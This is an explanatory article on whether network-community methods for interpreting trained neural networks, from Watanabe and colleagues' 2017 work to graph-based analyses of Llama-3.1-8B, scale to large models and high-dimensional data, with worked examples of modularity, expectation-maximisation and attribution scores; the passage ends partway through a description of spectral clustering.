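# Do network-community explanations of trained neural networks scale to large models and high-dimensional data?

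## What is a network-community explanation, and what would it take for one to scale?

A network-community explanation divides a trained neural network into groups of neurons and states what each group does. To produce one, a researcher treats the network as a graph, runs an algorithm that sorts the neurons into groups, and works out each group's role. The approach goes back to *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017), which applied it to networks with tens of neurons per layer. Language models now have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and it is not obvious that this kind of explanation still works at that size.

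### Neurons, weights and graphs

A neuron is a unit that computes one number. It multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A layered network arranges its neurons in rows called layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. Each later layer computes its numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer holds the output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples.

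Training sets a network's weights, and nobody can see what the network has learned by reading a list of them. Even a toy network with three layers of 45 neurons has 2 × 45 × 45 = 4,050 weights if every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has about eight billion.

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge links two nodes. An edge can carry a number, its edge weight, that gives the strength of the link. A neural network can be treated as a graph by making each neuron a node and each connection an edge, with the size of the connection as the edge weight. Watanabe and colleagues used a cruder method, drawing an edge only where a connection's absolute weight reached a chosen threshold.

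A community is a group of nodes that a community detection algorithm picks out from the pattern of edges. In the usual picture, which comes from social networks, members of a community have many edges to each other and few to other nodes, like a circle of friends.

### Scoring a division with modularity

Most graphs allow an enormous number of divisions, so an algorithm needs a score to choose between them. The standard one is modularity, written Q. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined it as

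Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

where the sum runs over the communities. The term eᵢᵢ is the share of all edges that lie inside community i. The term aᵢ is the share of all edge ends that attach to nodes in community i. If the ends paired up at random, both ends of an edge would land in community i with probability aᵢ². So Q is the share of edges inside communities minus the share that chance alone would put there.

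Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are seven edges: three in each triangle and the bridge. If each triangle is a community, six of the seven edges lie inside communities, which gives 6/7. The bridge gives one of its ends to each side, so each triangle has seven of the fourteen edge ends, and a = 1/2 for both. The chance term is then 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and

Q = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36.

Other divisions of the same graph have a lower Q. If all six nodes form a single community, the fraction of edges inside it is 1, but the chance term is also 1, so Q = 0. If the communities are the two nodes joined by the bridge and the remaining pair in each triangle, three of the seven edges are inside communities and Q is about 0.08.

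Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong community structure typically have a Q between about 0.3 and 0.7. In one of their examples, a network of 145 physicists with edges between those who had written a paper together, the network split into 13 communities with Q = 0.72. Drawing each community as a circle, with lines between the circles, made the tangled network simple enough to take in at a glance.

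The best division of one part of a graph under this score depends on how big the rest of the graph is, which matters for scaling. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) prove this effect, known as the resolution limit, in *Modularity and random graphs*. Suppose the two joined triangles are part of a larger graph but have no edges to the rest of it. The proof implies that once the whole graph has at least 25 edges, the highest-scoring division always keeps all six nodes together. A researcher who wants small communities in a big graph has to adjust the score or use a different one.

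### Why layers break the usual assumption

Unlike members of a circle of friends, neurons in the same layer of a layered network have no edges between them. They connect only to the layers before and after. A group of neurons within one layer therefore has no internal edges, however closely its members work together.

Network scientists call a graph assortative when nodes connect mostly within their own group and disassortative when they connect mostly outside it. Newman and Leicht, in *Mixture models and exploratory analysis in networks*, give an example of each. Friendships among the 34 members of a karate club are assortative because most ran within one of the two factions into which the club later split. The disassortative example is a network of 112 common adjectives and nouns from *David Copperfield*, with an edge between two words that appear side by side. Adjectives mostly appear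 next to nouns, so most edges run from one group to the other. The adjectives still form a group because they resemble each other in what they connect to.

Newman and Leicht used that resemblance to define a group as a set of nodes with similar patterns of connection. Their method recovered the karate club's split exactly and classified 89% of the words correctly, without the user having to specify the kind of structure in advance. Watanabe and colleagues extended this method to layered networks, applying it to one layer at a time.

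For example, suppose hidden neurons A and B both connect to inputs 1 and 2, while hidden neurons C and D both connect to inputs 3 and 4. The natural groups within layers are {A, B}, {C, D}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. None of these groups has an internal edge, so this division scores Q = −1/4. Watanabe and colleagues avoided this problem by computing Q on a modified graph, in which the weight of the link between two neurons is the number of neighbours they share. A and B share two neighbours and A and C share none, so the same four groups now score 3/4.

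Suppose a network has one hidden layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and all connections count equally. This network is a complete multipartite graph, and McDiarmid and Skerman note that the highest possible modularity for such graphs is exactly 0. The wiring alone therefore contains no communities, so any communities must come from how strong training has made each connection, or from how the neurons behave when the network runs.

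### What the explanation promises

Network-community explanations are attractive because they would summarize thousands or billions of weights as a few groups with roles that one can name. Watanabe and colleagues built a test case with a known answer. They merged three unrelated data sets into one, trained a single network on it with 45 neurons in each layer, and found that the communities they detected separated the network into three independent parts.

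They also tried the method on real data about Japanese municipalities, training a network to predict some statistics about a town from others. The communities gave a rough account of how the network did this. For instance, one set of neurons served only to predict the numbers of various kinds of household, such as single-person and elderly ones, and used just a few inputs, including the working-age population. A town planner could check that description against common sense. A year later, NTT's *Interpreting deep learning from network structure* presented the method to a general audience as a way to understand black-box networks trained on "practical high-dimensional data sets", with self-driving cars and medical care as eventual uses.

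The dimension of a data set is the number of values in one input. The merged data set had 45 dimensions, while a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000. Network-community explanations can scale to more neurons or to higher-dimensional data, and the 2017 experiments went a short way in both directions.

### Ablation

Finding that some neurons form a group doesn't establish that the group does anything. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means setting the neurons' outputs to zero or to their average and looking at what changes.

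*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tests a community of six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, by setting them to zero. Given the text "Diagnostic services play an", the unmodified model predicts "essential" as the next word with probability 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction becomes "crucial", which cannot follow "an". These neurons seem to promote words that begin with a vowel.

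The result on one sentence could be a fluke, so the researchers repeated the test on 8,000 texts ending in "an". They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they move further from the original ones. Ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons gave values near zero.

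They then ran the test in reverse. They kept the six neurons, plus four that matter on a large share of all texts, and set the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the feed-forward parts of those six layers to zero. The median divergence was only 0.053. On these texts, the community is necessary for the prediction and, with the four added neurons, sufficient within its own layers. The test doesn't show that these neurons are sufficient on their own, because the model's other 26 layers and the attention parts that carry information between words kept running throughout.

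### Four tests of scaling

Watanabe and colleagues were optimistic about size. They wrote that community detection "can be employed for large size networks", as was well known, and that "larger datasets with higher dimensions" would reveal more about layered networks. The first remark is true, but it settles only the first of four things one could mean by saying that the approach scales:

1. The computation finishes in reasonable time.
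2. The communities are clearer than chance would produce.
3. The communities have a causal role, and together they explain much of what the network does.
4. People can read the result.

Even the first is not guaranteed. The running time of Newman and Girvan's fastest algorithm grows with the cube of the number of nodes on a sparse graph, and they put its practical limit at about 10,000 nodes. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. A graph with that many nodes would be 46 times the limit and take nearly 100,000 times as long to process. Faster algorithms have since removed this obstacle. Shilov and colleagues used one, Leiden, on a graph built from the model's behaviour on ten million texts.

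Newman and Girvan warned that their algorithms always return some division, even of a completely random network, so completing the computation doesn't show that the communities are real. A high modularity score doesn't show it either. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that random graphs can have high modularity, because links cluster by chance and, among the many possible divisions, some will match those clusters. McDiarmid and Skerman showed that in a random graph whose nodes have d edges on average, the highest Q is roughly proportional to 1/√d across a wide range of densities, so sparse random graphs score well above zero and dense ones score close to it. A score of 0.4 therefore means little without the score of a randomised version of the same graph (a null model) for comparison.

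People can read the municipality network's communities, which fit in one diagram and suggest a plausible interpretation, but the evidence for it is limited. Watanabe and colleagues reported no ablations. They also conceded that network analysis had no established statistical test for such a structure and that what people learn from it depends partly on who analyzes it. The explanation passes the fourth test, but it is unclear whether it passes the second and third.

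The results for Llama-3.1-8B are nearly the opposite. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities and tested them causally, which is far more than anyone did for the municipality network. But at least one community passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency on only 10.3% of new texts, even though passing in a single layer was enough to count. When neurons were shuffled between groups, the figure was about 3%. So the communities do better than chance, and many have a causal role. But most of the model's predictions remain unexplained, so the third test is only half passed at best.

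Interpreting the communities is even harder. The researchers divided the graph at six levels of detail, and one level produced 5,281 communities that each explained at least ten texts. A person who spent ten minutes on each community would need about 880 hours. They had another language model label the communities instead, and they caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

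## How did the first methods work?

The method of Watanabe and colleagues works best when most of a network's weights are close to zero, so it starts by training the network to have such weights. It then builds a graph from the larger weights, groups the neurons in each layer into communities, and draws a simpler diagram of communities instead of neurons.

### From weights to zeros and ones

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the error small. Watanabe and colleagues instead minimised

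H = (n/2) · E + λ · Σ|w|

where n is the number of training examples, E is the average squared error, and the sum adds up the absolute values of all the weights. The second term is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. At every training step the penalty pulls each weight towards zero by the same small amount, whatever the weight's size. A weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset that pull, so the useless ones end up near zero.

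The method then applies a cut-off, ξ, to the weights. For each layer, it fills in two tables of zeros and ones. In table A, A(i, k) is 1 if the weight between neuron i in the previous layer and neuron k in this layer has an absolute value of at least ξ, and 0 otherwise. Table B records the connections to the next layer in the same way. With ξ = 0.3, weights of 0.31 and −5 each count as one connection, and a weight of 0.29 counts as none. The researchers removed any neuron that had no connections left.

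### Sorting a layer into communities

The sorting uses a mixture model, which is a statistical model in which every item belongs to one of several hidden groups and each group produces its own kind of data. Here the items are the neurons of one layer and the data are their connections. The model has three sets of unknown numbers:

- π(c) is the share of the layer's neurons that belong to community c.
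- τ(c, i) is the probability that a connection into community c comes from neuron i in the previous layer.
- τ′(c, j) is the probability that a connection out of community c goes to neuron j in the next layer.

The π values add up to 1, as do the τ values of each community and its τ′ values. If g(k) stands for the community of neuron k, the likelihood of the two tables together with a particular assignment of neurons to communities is

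Pr(A, B, g) = Πₖ [ π(g(k)) · Πᵢ τ(g(k), i)^A(i, k) · Πⱼ τ′(g(k), j)^B(k, j) ]

The exponents are all 0 or 1, so for each neuron, the formula multiplies the share π of its community by one τ for every incoming connection and one τ′ for every outgoing connection. A missing connection contributes a factor of 1 and so has no direct effect.

If the communities were known, it would be easy to work out π, τ and τ′, and if those were known, it would be easy to work out the communities. Neither is known. The standard way around this is expectation-maximisation, which starts from random values and improves each side in turn. Let q(k, c) be the probability that neuron k belongs to community c. The method first computes

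q(k, c) = π(c) · Πᵢ τ(c, i)^A(i, k) · Πⱼ τ′(c, j)^B(k, j) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all communities)

and then uses the result to update the rest, where l is the number of neurons in the layer:

π(c) = Σₖ q(k, c) / l

τ(c, i) = Σₖ q(k, c) A(i, k) / Σₖ,ᵢ q(k, c) A(i, k)

τ′(c, j) = Σₖ q(k, c) B(k, j) / Σₖ,ⱼ q(k, c) B(k, j)

The new τ(c, i) is the share of the community's incoming connections that come from neuron i, where a neuron with a 77% chance of being in the community counts as 0.77 of a member.

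### One update by hand

Take the four hidden neurons of the earlier example. A and B connect to inputs 1 and 2, while C and D connect to inputs 3 and 4. Suppose also that A and B connect to output 1, and C and D to output 2. There are two communities, and the random start happens to lean slightly the right way:

- π = 0.5 for both communities.
- Community 1 has τ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) for the four inputs and τ′ = (0.6, 0.4) for the two outputs.
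- Community 2 has τ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and τ′ = (0.4, 0.6).

For neuron A, community 1 scores 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.027, and community 2 scores 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008. So the probability that A belongs to community 1 is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.008) ≈ 0.77. B has the same connections, so it has the same probability. For C and D the two scores are swapped, so their probability of belonging to community 1 is about 0.23.

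Now update the parameters. The average of 0.77, 0.77, 0.23 and 0.23 is 0.5, so π stays where it was. Input 1 connects to A and B, which contribute 0.77 each to the top of the fraction for τ(1, 1). Every neuron has two incoming connections, so the bottom is 2 × (0.77 + 0.77 + 0.23 + 0.23) = 4. The new τ(1, 1) is therefore 1.54 / 4 ≈ 0.39, up from 0.3. By the same arithmetic, τ(1, 3) falls from 0.2 to 0.11 and τ′(1, 1) rises from 0.6 to 0.77. Community 1 now fits A and B better than it did, so the next round is more decisive:

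| Neurons | Probability of community 1, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.77 | 0.97 | more than 0.999 |
| C and D | 0.23 | 0.03 | less than 0.001 |

The method then puts each neuron in its likeliest community, here {A, B} and {C, D}.

The result depends on the starting values. If both communities began with identical values, all four neurons would have a probability of 0.5 in every round. Newman and Leicht pointed this out for their original version and warned that different random starts can lead to different answers, because the procedure climbs to a nearby peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. Watanabe and colleagues ran 200 rounds from each of ten random starts and kept the result with the highest expected log-likelihood.

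Ten starts may have been too few. Later the same year, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) acknowledged in *Recursive Extraction of Modular Structure from Layered Neural Networks* that the method's convergence was not stable enough and depended on the initial values. They proposed a version that cycles through training, community detection and pruning. By April 2018 they were using 300 starts, still on small networks.

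### Bundled connections

Even with the neurons sorted, a diagram with every connection in it would be a tangle. The last step replaces the many connections between two communities in neighbouring layers with a single line, which the researchers call a bundled connection. They proposed four rules for when to draw one:

1. Draw it if there is at least one connection between the two communities.
2. Draw it if the number of connections, divided by the number possible, is at least a threshold ζ.
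3. Apply rule 2, then keep a line from a to b only if no other community in a's layer connects more densely to b, or if a connects to no other community in b's layer more densely.
4. Apply rule 2, then keep the line only if both of those conditions hold.

They used rule 2 for the merged data set and rule 3 for the Japanese municipalities, with ζ = 0.3 for both. Finally, they deleted communities that had no bundled connection towards the output.

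The rules make the diagram easy to read, but they leave out information. Two communities of 15 neurons each have 225 possible connections between them. Under rule 2 with ζ = 0.3, the diagram shows a line if at least 68 of these connections exist. A reader therefore cannot tell a pair of communities with 67 connections from a pair with none.

### Testing on three merged networks

Watanabe and colleagues made the merged data set from three small networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 15 outputs. They gave the networks random weights, then set every weight between −1 and 1 to zero. They fed each network its own random inputs and added a little noise to the outputs. Then they joined the three data sets side by side and trained a new network on 3,000 of the combined examples.

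The method recovered the three parts even though the new network was given no information that its 45 inputs came in three unrelated sets. The network could have connected any input to any hidden neuron.

This is a success, but the test was favourable in two ways. The researchers asked for three communities per layer, which was the correct number. Also, every weight in the networks that generated the data was either exactly zero or larger than 1 in absolute value, so a cut-off of 0.3 would easily separate the two groups. The trained network did not have to copy those weights, but the task had a solution with a clear gap.

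They then made the test harder by adding links between the three parts. Each link joined a group of 15 neurons in one part to a group in the next layer of another part, with random weights. They varied the number of links, κ, from one to ten. The method sorted the neurons almost correctly up to κ = 7 and failed from κ = 8 onwards.

That is fairly robust, because with three parts and two steps between layers, there are only 12 places where such a link can go, and seven links fill more than half of them if none repeats. The method fails because, as the links multiply, two groups in the same layer come to share most of their neighbours, and it can no longer separate them. The exact number of links at which it fails is less certain, since the researchers showed one diagram for each κ and gave no error rate.

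### Signs and unconnected neurons

The 2017 method ignores the sign of each weight, so it can group neurons that have opposite effects. Suppose two hidden neurons have weights that differ only in sign, and one raises the output for "cat" while the other lowers it. Their rows of zeros and ones are identical, so they get identical probabilities in every round and are always placed in the same community.

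*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, April 2018) fixed this by using four tables instead of two. A⁺ records the connections from the previous layer with a weight of ξ or more, and A⁻ records those with a weight of −ξ or less. B⁺ and B⁻ do the same for the next layer. Each community has a separate set of probabilities for each table.

The new version also changes the statistical model so that it can handle neurons with no connections. In the 2017 version, such a neuron contributes no τ or τ′, so its probability of belonging to a community is that community's share of the layer. A community made up entirely of such neurons is impossible, because its τ values must add up to 1 and it has no connections to share out. The new version borrows a model from *Detecting groups of similar components in complex networks* (Wang and Lai, 2008),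 which had identified the same weakness in Newman and Leicht's method. One of that paper's examples is a star, in which a central node points to several outer nodes and the outer nodes point nowhere. The natural groups are the centre and the outer nodes, but Newman and Leicht's method puts every node in one group because it requires each group to have at least one outgoing link.

Wang and Lai's solution was to count missing links as evidence too. For the positive connections from the previous layer, the factor for neuron k in community c becomes

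Πᵢ τ⁺(c, i)^A⁺(i, k) · (1 − τ⁺(c, i))^(1 − A⁺(i, k))

and the other three tables get a factor of the same form. If the connection exists, the formula multiplies by the probability that it would, and if it doesn't, the formula multiplies by the probability that it wouldn't. The τ values no longer have to add up to 1, and the update is simpler than before:

τ⁺(c, i) = Σₖ q(k, c) A⁺(i, k) / Σₖ q(k, c)

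This is the share of the community's members that have a positive connection from neuron i. Neurons with no connections now fit into a community whose τ values are all close to zero.

The researchers repeated the merged-network test with 5,000 training examples and two hidden layers instead of one. As before, they set the number of communities to three, and the communities found in each layer corresponded to the three original networks.

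### The threshold problem

The 2018 paper says that the structure in the earlier diagrams "changes greatly" with ζ, the threshold for bundled connections. It adds that changing the threshold can lead to a different account of how the network works, and that the best setting is unknown. This is a serious problem for an explanation, because two researchers who set ζ to 0.3 and 0.4 may reach different accounts of the same network, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

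To address this, Watanabe and colleagues instead described each community by how strongly it responds to each input and affects each output. They presented the results as independent of any such setting, which is true only once the communities are fixed, because the communities still depend on the weight cut-off ξ and the number of communities requested.

The choice of ξ matters, and the values the researchers used span a factor of 1,000. In their 2017 experiments they set it to 0.3 for the merged data and 0.5 for the municipalities. In 2018 they used 0.3, 0.005 and 0.0005 on three data sets.

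One of the 2017 experiments shows how much the results can depend on the cut-off ξ, below which weights are deleted. Watanabe and colleagues trained 300 small networks per setting and tested whether those with clearer communities, as measured by modularity, also made smaller errors on new data. With λ = 10⁻⁵ and ξ = 0.3 they did, with a correlation of −0.43 between modularity and error, but with ξ = 0.6 the correlation was only 0.04. The cut-off mattered less under a weaker L1 penalty. With λ = 10⁻⁷, the same change in ξ moved the correlation only from −0.61 to −0.55. The stronger penalty had probably shrunk useful weights below 0.6, so the higher cut-off deleted them.

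The researchers suggested choosing λ and ξ by cross-validation, which means training with many values and keeping those that give the smallest error on held-out data. They added that this takes heavy computation, even for the networks they were discussing, which had a few dozen neurons per layer.

### What a large pretrained model may not supply

Someone explaining an existing language model usually cannot retrain it with an L1 penalty, and without the penalty there is no reason to expect most weights to be near zero. The obvious shortcut is to apply the cut-off anyway and treat small weights as absent.

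Research on pruning, which deletes weights so that models need fewer resources to run, shows how much damage this can do. The damage is usually measured by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 5 is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports that deleting the smallest half of the weights in Llama 2 7B, an older language model from Meta, raises its perplexity from 5.47 to 16.03. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports that the same model's perplexity was 14.90 with 50% of the weights deleted, 59.26 with 55% deleted, and about 3,700 with 60% deleted, at which point the model is useless.

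Deleting weights from the graph doesn't change the model itself. But if the model can't perform its task without those weights, the graph leaves out part of how the model performs it. A lower cut-off would keep them but produce a graph with billions of edges, in which nearly every neuron connects to nearly every neuron in the neighbouring layers.

The pruning results leave some hope for the approach. In *AutoAssumption*, twelve other methods also remove half of the weights in Llama 2 7B, and the perplexity stays between 6.67 and 7.39. So many weights are dispensable, but absolute size alone is a poor guide to which ones. Larger models also tolerate a cut by absolute size better. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Llama 2 70B still had a perplexity of 8.20 with 60% of its weights removed this way, though it too collapsed at 70%. Watanabe and colleagues did not report how well their own networks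 predicted after the cut, which would have been a useful check on ξ.

The method also assumes that a neuron connects only to the layers immediately before and after it. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every later layer reads. A neuron in layer 2 can therefore affect layer 20 directly, but tables A and B have no place to record this.

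Sorting each layer separately also splits up communities that span several layers. One of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there", and it consists of nine neurons in nine layers. A method that works one layer at a time would put these neurons in nine different communities. The bundled connections only join neighbouring layers, so they could not reunite the neurons either.

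The user also has to choose the number of communities. Three was correct for the merged data by construction, but the five communities per layer in the municipality network were a choice. In October 2018, Watanabe acknowledged in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* that the groups may change greatly with this number and that no criterion determines the best one. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, nobody knows whether to use ten communities or a thousand. Shilov and colleagues avoided choosing a single number by pooling the communities from all six of their levels of detail.

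In 2017, Watanabe and colleagues suggested that later versions of their method could use the actual sizes of the weights, connections to layers further away, or the outputs of the neurons. The last suggestion is closest to what Shilov and colleagues did nine years later, when they connected neurons that mattered for the same predictions and left the weights out of the graph.

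## How is a large model turned into a graph, and what does finding its communities cost?

Watanabe and colleagues built their graph from the weights between neighbouring layers. That works when each neuron has its own weight to every neuron in the next layer, but large models are wired differently. Image classifiers reuse the same few weights across the whole picture, and in a transformer no feed-forward neuron connects directly to another. So researchers have to decide what counts as a node and an edge before they can run any algorithm, and their choice strongly affects the communities they find.

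### Why the old graph does not fit

A convolutional network, the classic design for image classifiers, slides small grids of weights called filters across a picture. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, which is a map of where some pattern occurs. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 64 channels in its first layer, each with 224 × 224 values. Counting every value as a neuron gives 3.2 million neurons in that layer. The 50,176 neurons in a channel share the same weights, so most neurons in the graph would be copies of others.

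In a transformer, a feed-forward neuron takes its input from the residual stream, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, and adds a multiple of its own 4,096 fixed output weights to that stream. One could compute an edge weight for two neurons in different layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's output weights by the later neuron's input weights, position by position, and adding up the products. Almost none of these sums would be exactly zero, so nearly every such pair would be connected. For 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 89 billion edges.

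Even those edges would miss some of the connections between neurons. Attention copies information from earlier words to later ones, and how much it copies depends on the text. A neuron that is active on the word "cards" may affect a neuron three words later in one sentence but not in another, so no fixed number in the model gives the strength of that link.

### Channels as nodes

For convolutional networks there is a simple solution, which is to treat a whole channel as one node. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, gave the edge between channels i and j the weight

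w(i, j) = Σₐ,ᵦ |Fᵢⱼ(a, b)|

where Fᵢⱼ is the small grid of weights through which channel i feeds channel j. This sum is the L1 norm. For a 3 × 3 grid with a column of 1s, a column of 0s and a column of −1s, which detects vertical edges, the weight is 6.

Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values between layers, so a small filter weight can have a large effect. To correct for this, Filan and colleagues divided the weights by the channel's standard deviation and multiplied them by the network's learned scaling factor. They also tried the L2 norm, which squares the weights before adding them, and got essentially the same results.

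This makes the graph much smaller. The layer sizes of VGG-16 add up to 4,224 convolutional channels, with about 1.6 million edges between neighbouring layers. Larger images add positions to each channel but no new channels, so the graph stays the same size. In that narrow sense, the approach scales to high-dimensional images.

Like the 2017 method, the L1 norm ignores the signs of weights, so it cannot distinguish a filter that strengthens a channel from one that suppresses it. Filan and colleagues also left out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. In the standard VGG-16, those final layers hold about 124 million of the 138 million weights, so the graph covers only about a tenth of the network's weights.

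### Neurons that behave alike

Another option is to ignore the weights and connect neurons whose behaviour is similar. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, ran K inputs through a network and measured the similarity of neurons i and j by the absolute value of their covariance:

S(i, j) = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ) · (hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Here hᵢ(xₖ) is the output of neuron i on input k, and h̄ᵢ is its average output. Dividing S(i, j) by √(S(i, i) · S(j, j)) gives a number between 0 and 1 and prevents a few highly variable neurons from dominating the graph.

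Suppose three neurons have these outputs on four pictures:

- A: 2, 0, 2, 0
- B: 1, 0, 1, 0
- C: 1, 1, 0, 0

A and B rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.67 and a normalised similarity of 1. A and C have a covariance of 0, so no edge connects them.

Covariance compares what makes two neurons respond. Lange and colleagues also compared what the neurons do to the network's output:

S(i, j) = |Σₖ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ) · (∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)| / K

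The derivative ∂yₒ/∂hᵢ is the change in output o for a small change in neuron i. Two neurons are similar by this measure if they change the outputs in the same direction, or in exactly opposite directions. The researchers tried two further measures, one based on each neuron's sensitivity to the input and one on second derivatives of the training error, and used all four measures with and without normalisation.

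In 249 small networks that classify handwritten digits, these measures did not give the broadly consistent results the researchers had expected. Measures based on the input mostly produced similar groups of neurons, as did measures based on the output, but the groups from the two families had little in common. The same split appeared in untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly.

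This makes it harder to say what a community does. Neurons can respond to the same pictures but push the network towards different answers, or the reverse. These networks had only 64 neurons per hidden layer, so the result may not hold for large models, but there is no obvious reason why larger networks would remove the disagreement.

Computing the similarities is feasible even for a language model. Thirty layers of Llama-3.1-8B have 430,080 feed-forward neurons, which form about 9.2 × 10¹⁰ pairs. Computing the covariances over ten million inputs takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. This would take a little over an hour at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a reasonable assumption for a modern GPU. Storing the results is harder, because four bytes for each pair add up to 370 gigabytes.

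Building a separate graph for each layer avoids the memory problem. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* does this for two small Google models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B. The nodes in each graph are 16,384 features from a transcoder, an extra network that imitates a feed-forward layer using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Edges connect features that are active together, based on data from a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has only about 134 million pairs of features, but the graphs cannot contain a community that spans several layers.

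### Neurons that matter for the same predictions

Shilov and colleagues needed a graph that covers many layers at once. They connected neurons that are important for the same predictions, and measured importance by

a = |h · ∂log p/∂h|

where h is the neuron's output and p is the probability of the word that the model considers most likely to come next. The score is high only if the neuron is active on the text and the prediction is sensitive to it, so it combines the input side and the output side that Lange and colleagues had measured separately.

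The score estimates how much log p would fall if the neuron's output were zero. A neuron with an output of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has a score of 0.6, so setting its output to zero would lower log p by about 0.6, multiplying p by e⁻⁰·⁶ ≈ 0.55. This assumes that log p changes linearly as the neuron's output shrinks to zero, which is only approximately true.

The estimate scores every neuron at once, using one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Ablating the neurons one by one would take 430,080 forward passes for each text.

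Shilov and colleagues checked the score against neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to arithmetic by a more laborious method. For addition problems, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 known ones. Forty neurons chosen at random from that layer would include 0.08 of the known ones on average. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 contained 14 of the 15 known neurons.

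They also built graphs from a million texts using other scores, and tested whether the resulting communities had a causal role. With the full score, at least one community passed the test on 9.9% of texts. With gradients alone the figure was 6.3%, and with activations alone it was below 2.8%, slightly worse than for communities with shuffled members. So for this model, a graph that links neurons only because they are active together seems nearly useless for finding groups with a causal role. But the test used only the five most active neurons in each layer, and a graph of full covariances might do better.

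Using individual neurons as nodes is also a choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) supports it with evidence that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features, which are a popular alternative.

### From scores to edges

For each of ten million texts, Shilov and colleagues scored the neurons at the last position and kept the five highest in each layer. They left out the last two of the 32 layers, because importance there was spread over too many neurons. The other 30 layers give 150 neurons per text, which form 150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175 pairs, or about 1.1 × 10¹¹ joint appearances over all the texts.

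Raw counts would be misleading, because two neurons that are each important on many texts will often appear together by coincidence. The researchers therefore used a z-score as the edge weight, which measures how far a count exceeds what the neurons' individual frequencies predict. The usual formula, which fits their description, is

z = (nᵢⱼ − E) / √E, with E = nᵢ · nⱼ / N

where nᵢ is the number of texts on which neuron i made the top five, nᵢⱼ is the number on which both neurons did, and N is the number of texts. They drew an edge only if the two neurons appeared together at least five times and z was at least 8.

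The formula gives these minimum counts for two equally frequent neurons:

| Texts on which each neuron appears | Joint appearances expected by chance | Needed for z ≥ 8 | Needed for an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.025 | 2 | 5 |
| 3,488 (the average) | 1.2 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,253 | 1,253 |

The first row shows why a minimum count is necessary. Without it, two rare neurons would get an edge after appearing together only twice. The cut-offs are strict enough that, if every neuron had the average frequency and appeared independently of the others, only about 6,000 of the roughly 90 billion pairs would get an edge by chance.

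This graph solves two earlier problems. It can have edges between neurons in the same layer or 20 layers apart. It also doesn't depend on a fixed strength for attention, because the gradient reflects what the model computed on that particular text.

However, the graph only partly accounts for attention, because it records neurons only at the last position of each text. Shilov and colleagues give the example "2+5=", where some neurons may process the numbers as they appear and others may add them at the end. The graph cannot connect these two groups. A different collection of texts would also give a different graph of the same model. Half of the texts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages, and about 500,000 more were chosen for particular behaviours. The researchers found that the communities were sensitive to this choice of texts.

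### Spectral clustering

Filan and colleagues divided their channel graphs by spectral clustering, which looks for a division with a low normalised cut, or n-cut. Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, introduced this score for dividing pictures into regions. It is

n-cut = Σ (weight of the edges leaving community c) / (sum of the degrees in community c)

where a node's degree is the total weight of its edges. In the graph of two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle has one edge leaving it and a degree sum of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Splitting off a single corner instead gives 2/2 + 2/12 ≈ 1.17. Dividing by the degree sums is what makes such lopsided divisions score badly.

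Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. Instead of putting each node in a community straight away, it gives each node a few numbers and makes them similar for strongly connected nodes. The steps, as set out by von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, are:

1. Write the edge weights in a table W and the degrees on the diagonal of a table D. Compute L = D − W.
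2. Find the k solutions of Lf = λDf with the smallest λ. Each solution f, called an eigenvector, is a list with one number per node.
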